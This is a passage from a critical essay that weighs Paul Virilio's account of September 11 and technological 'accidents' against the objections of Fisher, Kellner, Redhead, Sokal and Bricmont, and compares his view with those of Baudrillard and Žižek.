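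In the epilogue to *Crepuscular Dawn*, dated May 2002, Virilio gives a different reason for calling September 11 a global event. He told Lotringer that New York was "what Sarajevo was", comparing it to the city where an assassination set off the First World War. Obajtek-Kirkwood quotes him calling September 11 "the attack in the first war of globalization" and reports that he feared a worldwide civil war. On this view, the event became global through its consequences, whether or not anyone watched it live.

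That is more convincing, but Sarajevo is an awkward model for a theory about the speed of light. In 1914 the news travelled by telegraph, and the governments of Europe then took a month to go to war. Historians can still argue about which of them was most to blame because each could have acted otherwise. Virilio recognised this in practice when he told *Revista FAMECOS* in the autumn of 2001 that the answer to the attacks had to be more political than military, and that the worst outcome would be a confrontation with Iraq. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. His warning was a good one, and it made sense only if governments could choose how to respond to the attacks instead of being caught in a chain reaction.

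### "Deliberate accidents" in a museum

The strongest claim is that the distinction itself is dissolving. Virilio presented it most visibly in the exhibition *Ce qui arrive*, which ran in Paris from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003. According to the Fondation Cartier's *Paul Virilio Unknown Quantity* (2002), the exhibition aimed to open a discussion of accidents as an indirect consequence of human inventions. Upstairs, an installation by the architect Lebbeus Woods and a huge sculpture by Nancy Rubins suggested suspension and falling. Downstairs, visitors watched artists' films and old television footage. The 232-page catalogue, which *Unknown Quantity* also describes, includes seven texts by Virilio and his conversation with Svetlana Alexievich, who had interviewed survivors of Chernobyl.

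On the foundation's website, photographs from this "museum of accidents" appeared under headings for natural disasters, industrial accidents, pollution, air crashes, and wrecks and derailments. The last heading was "deliberate accidents". So the organisers gave attacks their own heading but still classed them as accidents.

Virilio wrote in the foreword that responsibility to future generations required people to exhibit accidents now. The artist and critic Nechvatal, in *Joseph Nechvatal on "Ce qui arrive" / "Unknown Quantity"*, called this claim of responsibility fraudulent and most of the show deeply irresponsible. That is too harsh, because there are good reasons to put an attack beside an earthquake. A hospital has to treat crushed limbs whatever brought the building down, and an evacuation plan has to work in both cases. But only the attack has perpetrators who can be put on trial.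 Calling both events accidents played down this difference, which visitors needed if they wanted to know who should answer for each disaster.

The sociologist Steve Redhead, who edited a selection of Virilio's writings, read Virilio as arguing that attack and accident are becoming indistinguishable. But Redhead thought the theory was often too general to help anyone study real accidents, and that Virilio was better understood as an artist than as a social theorist. Redhead wanted a sociology of the accident that examined how particular systems failed. For September 11, this meant studying the intelligence agencies, the governments that hadn't acted against al-Qaeda earlier, airport and airline security, and the air force's patrols. He also noticed that when newsreaders say a disaster was "only an accident", everyone relaxes and nobody examines the system.

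The 9/11 Commission had already done much of this work in 2004. It found that the CIA had known about two of the hijackers for more than a year before it asked, in August 2001, for their names to go on a watchlist. On the day, screening procedures picked out more than half of the nineteen hijackers, but this led only to extra care with their checked bags. The air force had nine minutes' warning of the first crash, the most it got for any of the four planes. These findings are more usable than anything Virilio's theory offers, because each points to people who could have acted differently and to something their successors could change.

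Still, a list of failures explains only why the defences didn't stop the attack, and fixing them can create new weaknesses, as Virilio would have expected. After 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force from outside. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out and flew into a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Two days later a French prosecutor, citing the cockpit voice recording, announced that he had done it on purpose, so "deliberate accident" is a fair description of what he did with that door.

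## Is the book a sound argument, and is it fair to technology?

On his blog, k-punk, Mark Fisher wrote that single sentences and even paragraphs of *Ground Zero* made sense to him, but that the whole book "just doesn't add up". Virilio jumps from Lenin to Big Brother, the film director Fritz Lang and bioethics, and Fisher could find no thesis connecting them. He suspected that there was another text behind the book, meant for initiates, that would explain it. He didn't object to the jumps themselves. He thought Žižek also jumps between subjects, but that readers can always tell what connects Žižek's concerns.

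Obajtek-Kirkwood admires Virilio, but his digressions bothered her too. She found *Crepuscular Dawn* more satisfying to read, largely because of how Lotringer questions him.

Fisher went too far in saying that the book has no thesis. Memphis Flyer's *to be real*, a newspaper review of the three Verso books, quotes a sentence in which Virilio more or less states one: the aim of the love of madness in science and technology is "the self-extermination of a species that is too slow". But the book doesn't argue for this thesis. *Interpreting the world*, a hostile review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, calls Virilio's method "bad montage", meaning that he lines up loosely related quotations instead of explaining how one idea leads to another. On pages 4–5, for example, he compares a harmless remark by the head of a European ethics committee with a line from the Hitler Youth handbook. This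 is a serious accusation, and placing the two quotations side by side doesn't show what their authors had in common.

Virilio had defended this way of writing since the 1980s. "I believe in suggestions, in the obvious quality of the implicit," he told Lotringer in *Pure War* (1983), their first book of interviews. As an architect he was used to building clear systems that worked, but he didn't think writing had to work that way. Armitage went further in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, an article published before *Ground Zero*. He doubted that theorists would gain much by trying to establish whether Virilio's ideas were true, because he saw the ideas as ethical and emotional responses to a technological culture. Redhead's view of Virilio as an artist supports a similar conclusion.

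There is something in this. A reader can take a good phrase from a suggestive writer and put it to use, and Fisher himself recommended treating Virilio as an "assembly kit" when he replied to comments on his post. (He added that when he went back to one of the earlier books, the ideas were less interesting than they had looked out of context.)

But the defence concedes a lot. An emotional response can be fitting or excessive, but it can't be evidence that September 11 grew out of five centuries of science. If Virilio was only offering suggestions, he also can't take credit for a prediction, as he did after the attacks. And he didn't always want to be excused from making factual claims. In March 2001 he told *Revista FAMECOS* that he was an experimentalist who followed the facts, and that he was content to point them out and develop arguments. After the attacks he told the same journal that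 there were no longer any optimists or pessimists, only realists and liars, and since he called himself a realist, he can't object when people ask whether what he says is true.

### Does Virilio see only the harm?

In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the American philosopher Douglas Kellner thought that Virilio had taken a good theory of weapons and applied it to everything else. The essay covers Virilio's work from the 1970s to the late 1990s, so it doesn't assess *Ground Zero*, but readers can look for the same habit there.

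Kellner thought Virilio was at his best on war. Virilio saw how armies had shaped cities and industry, and how faster weapons left politicians less time to think. He then applied the same model to computers. In a 1995 conversation with the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, he called the new technology an "information bomb", with its own fallout and radiation, and called its promoters "technology-monks" guilty of sins. Elsewhere he compared watching television to putting on a straitjacket. Kellner objected that the effects of these technologies were still disputed, and that Virilio prejudged them by using words such as "sin" and "fallout".

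Kellner's main counterexample is the computer. It began as a large, central machine controlled by the military and big organizations, but people later kept computers at home and used them for their own purposes. The internet also came out of defence research, and it gave a public voice to groups that the big broadcasters had ignored. Kellner concluded that technology is "a contested terrain", where governments, companies and ordinary users struggle over what a machine will be for. Virilio leaves out this struggle, and although he often cites the critic Walter Benjamin, who wanted to turn new media to progressive ends, Kellner says he never considers doing so himself.

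Kellner expected a "Microsoft capitalism" that would be less violent and more ecological than the military kind. That hope has dated, though he warned that it was too early to judge. His objection doesn't depend on the forecast. If a technology's effects vary with who controls it, a critic has to consider who that is. Kellner also conceded that a wholly negative critic can be a useful counterweight to all the praise new machines get.

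Virilio gave his best answer to this kind of criticism in the March 2001 interview. When da Silva suggested that his analysis left no opening for change, Virilio replied that he didn't want to prevent anything. He demanded that people civilize the internet, but he wasn't asking them to get rid of it. He said there was no progress without a study of the damage it did. He compared this to racing a motorcycle, where a rider who accelerates has to find the right angle for the bend.

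On this view accidents are useful because they show people a technology's limits. Virilio's example was the SOS signal, which he believed people had invented after the *Titanic* sank, although the ship had sent it. The same shipwreck offers a better example. After it, governments kept liners in service but agreed in 1914 that passenger ships must carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board and keep a constant radio watch.

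Virilio wavered on this position even in the interview. He also called cybernetics, the science of automatic control, "tyranny itself", and said it could produce a regime that would make Nazism look like a toy. He added that this was only a risk, but it's hard to see how anyone could civilize tyranny itself.

*Ground Zero* takes a moderate position in places. Virilio complains that systems of information have escaped "any precautionary principle", which suggests that he wants precautions rather than abolition. Obajtek-Kirkwood reads him this way throughout. She denies that he is an enemy of technology or of genetic research as such, and compares his warning to Rabelais's saying that science without conscience ruins the soul.

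The sentence about self-extermination makes a different claim. A shipwreck is an accident because the ship had another purpose, and that purpose is a reason to make ships safer. But if the sciences are *seeking* to exterminate the species, the deaths are their purpose, and there is nothing left to civilize. *Interpreting the world* quotes Virilio on a technologically based "abolition of human beings as such" and criticizes him for explicitly treating political differences in how people use a technique as irrelevant. Kellner makes the same objection, which fits this book better than it fits what Virilio had told *Revista FAMECOS* seven months earlier.

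Virilio also blames technology for changes that hardly need it. The horrors that the *Radical Philosophy* reviewer collects from the book include men marrying men, compulsory sex education, and girls who can have abortions without their parents' permission. Legislators can introduce all of these without new technology. The reviewer isn't entirely fair either, because the list is itself a montage of phrases scattered between pages 22 and 71. The reviewer also finds no reference in the book to the treatment of immigrants, which is hard to reconcile with Spencer's account of a passage on page 66 about displaced migrants.

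### Borrowed physics and the end of the world

The physicists Sokal and Bricmont made a narrower complaint in *Fashionable Nonsense*, their attack on the way French thinkers used science. In a chapter on Virilio, they found that the theorist of speed had confused velocity with acceleration. He wrote that physicists call acceleration and deceleration "positive and negative velocities". But a car braking from 100 to 50 kilometres an hour has negative acceleration while its velocity stays positive.

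He also announced that the "logistic equation" describes what he called dromospheric space, and gave it as mass times velocity. Mass times velocity is momentum. The logistic equation comes from the study of populations:

dx/dt = λx(1 − x)

Here x is the size of a population as a share of the most that its surroundings can support, and λ sets its growth rate. Growth is slow while x is small, fastest when x is one half, and slows toward zero as x approaches 1. The equation has nothing to do with speed, and Virilio was probably drawn to its name because he wrote so much about military logistics. Sokal and Bricmont also point out his mistake about Gödel's theorem. He presents it as a way of proving that something exists without producing an example, but Gödel's proof does produce one, a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute.

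The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont said they sympathised with many of Virilio's political and social views but thought his false physics did nothing to help those views. A review in the *London Review of Books* of *Intellectual Impostures*, the British edition of their book, said it made its general point well, though "to excess".

Redhead replied that the attack was ill-conceived. He argued that Sokal and Bricmont hadn't kept up with how complex science and social theory had become, and that Virilio had little in common with the other thinkers in their book except living in Paris. Armitage had likewise protested that Virilio was not a postmodernist. They may both be right about how to classify Virilio, but that doesn't correct his mistake about momentum. Redhead himself admitted that Virilio showed little sign of working at the cutting edge of science, and agreed with those who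 preferred to call his work a "poetics".

Sokal and Bricmont's objection mostly does not apply to *Ground Zero*. They took their examples from books that Virilio published between 1984 and 1995, and the passages that reviewers quote from *Ground Zero* contain no equations. Its phrase "a black hole of Progress" is clearly a metaphor. Virilio's political claim that instant news leaves people less time to think is just as plausible without any appeal to Einstein. Such an appeal would even weaken his case, because if signals at or near the speed of light were enough to transform politics, the electric telegraph should have done it in the nineteenth century, long before television.

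The criticism of his apocalyptic tone is stronger. Rhuthmos' *Réflexions sur une rythmique de l'apocalypse* (2010) is a letter to a friend about a radio interview that Virilio gave in January 2009, during the financial crisis. The letter-writer complains that "accident" and "catastrophe" recur like mantras and that metaphors replace logic. For example, Virilio moves from the pollution of substances to the "pollution" of distances, as if fast travel damaged a distance the way sewage damages a river. He never explains why speed is harmful in itself. He also leaves out evidence that doesn't fit his account, such as the spread of literacy in the poorest countries and the decline of the famines that recurred a century ago.

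The letter-writer adds that more than two years of crisis had passed without the final crash. This objection is weak, since two years isn't long and Virilio hadn't given a date. But without a date or a description of what will happen, his warning can never turn out wrong.

Most of the letter applies to *Ground Zero*, though it isn't about the book. Virilio names an attitude, "philofolly", without showing how it produced a reactor or a television channel, and he gives few examples of benefit alongside his examples of harm. He replied to critics who called him apocalyptic that the word means revelation, not the end of the world, and that they used it to avoid arguing with him. He was right about the Greek, and the meaning suits his idea that accidents reveal something. But the self-extermination of the species would also be the end of the world in the ordinary sense. Obajtek-Kirkwood says that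 he took no pleasure in such prospects and felt that critique was the only power left to him. That is probably true of his motives, but the book offers little help in judging how likely those prospects are.

### Three books against the "clash of civilizations"

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures, with Islam and the West as one example. Many people used this idea of a "clash of civilizations" to explain September 11. Spencer found that Baudrillard, Virilio and Žižek all rejected it because they thought it set up a false opposition between two sides that had much in common. All three looked for the origin of the attacks inside the Western order.

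Baudrillard argued in *The Spirit of Terrorism* that globalization was attacking itself. In his account, the terrorists used its aircraft and media, hid in ordinary American suburban life, and had a willingness to die, which was the one thing the system couldn't answer. He claimed that people in the West had already dreamt of such an event. In *Welcome to the Desert of the Real*, Žižek drew on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. He thought that liberal societies depend on a violent "underside" that they disown, and he compared bin Laden to Colonel Kurtz in *Apocalypse Now*, an American officer whose own army made him what he is and now wants to destroy him. Spencer adds that most of the hijackers' home countries were American allies, which he thinks supports Žižek.

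Virilio's common element is military technology. He treats total war, the Cold War and terrorism as stages in its advance, and argues that by 2001 an attack, like an image, could come from anywhere at any time. He thought the hijackers and the West were equally devoted to this technology, and that television also made them alike. On page 37, which *Interpreting the world* quotes, he describes a world "united beyond good and evil" by the inauthenticity that broadcasters in East and West share with Muslim viewers. After the attacks, Virilio told *Revista FAMECOS* that this was neither civilization against barbarism nor a war of religions, and he criticized George W. Bush for presenting it as the former. The *Radical Philosophy* reviewer is therefore unfair in calling his analysis the same as Bush's merely because both men spoke of an act of war. The reviewer has a better case against Baudrillard,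 whose earlier essays on the Gulf War made Islam the real challenge to the West and so brought back Huntington's clash of civilizations.

One can reject Huntington's idea of a war between civilizations without concluding that one civilization is attacking itself. In a public declaration in February 1998, bin Laden had given reasons including American troops in Saudi Arabia, American policy towards Iraq and support for Israel. These are complaints about what particular governments did, and they don't depend on either explanation. A theory that treats the attackers as a product of Western technology can't easily account for them.

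The three writers differ most over what might come next. Baudrillard thought the fall of the towers had made the end of global capitalism imaginable, and Spencer welcomed this new optimism. Žižek wanted a united Europe to stand up to the United States and admired the Israeli reservists who refused to serve in the occupied territories. Virilio saw no opportunity for change in the event, though Spencer found some promise of revolutionary struggle in his pages on the displaced poor.

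Virilio deserves credit for not looking for hope in the deaths of nearly three thousand people. The Memphis Flyer was understandably angry with Baudrillard for writing that the horror of dying in the towers was inseparable from the horror of living in them, and told him to try saying that to the victims' families.
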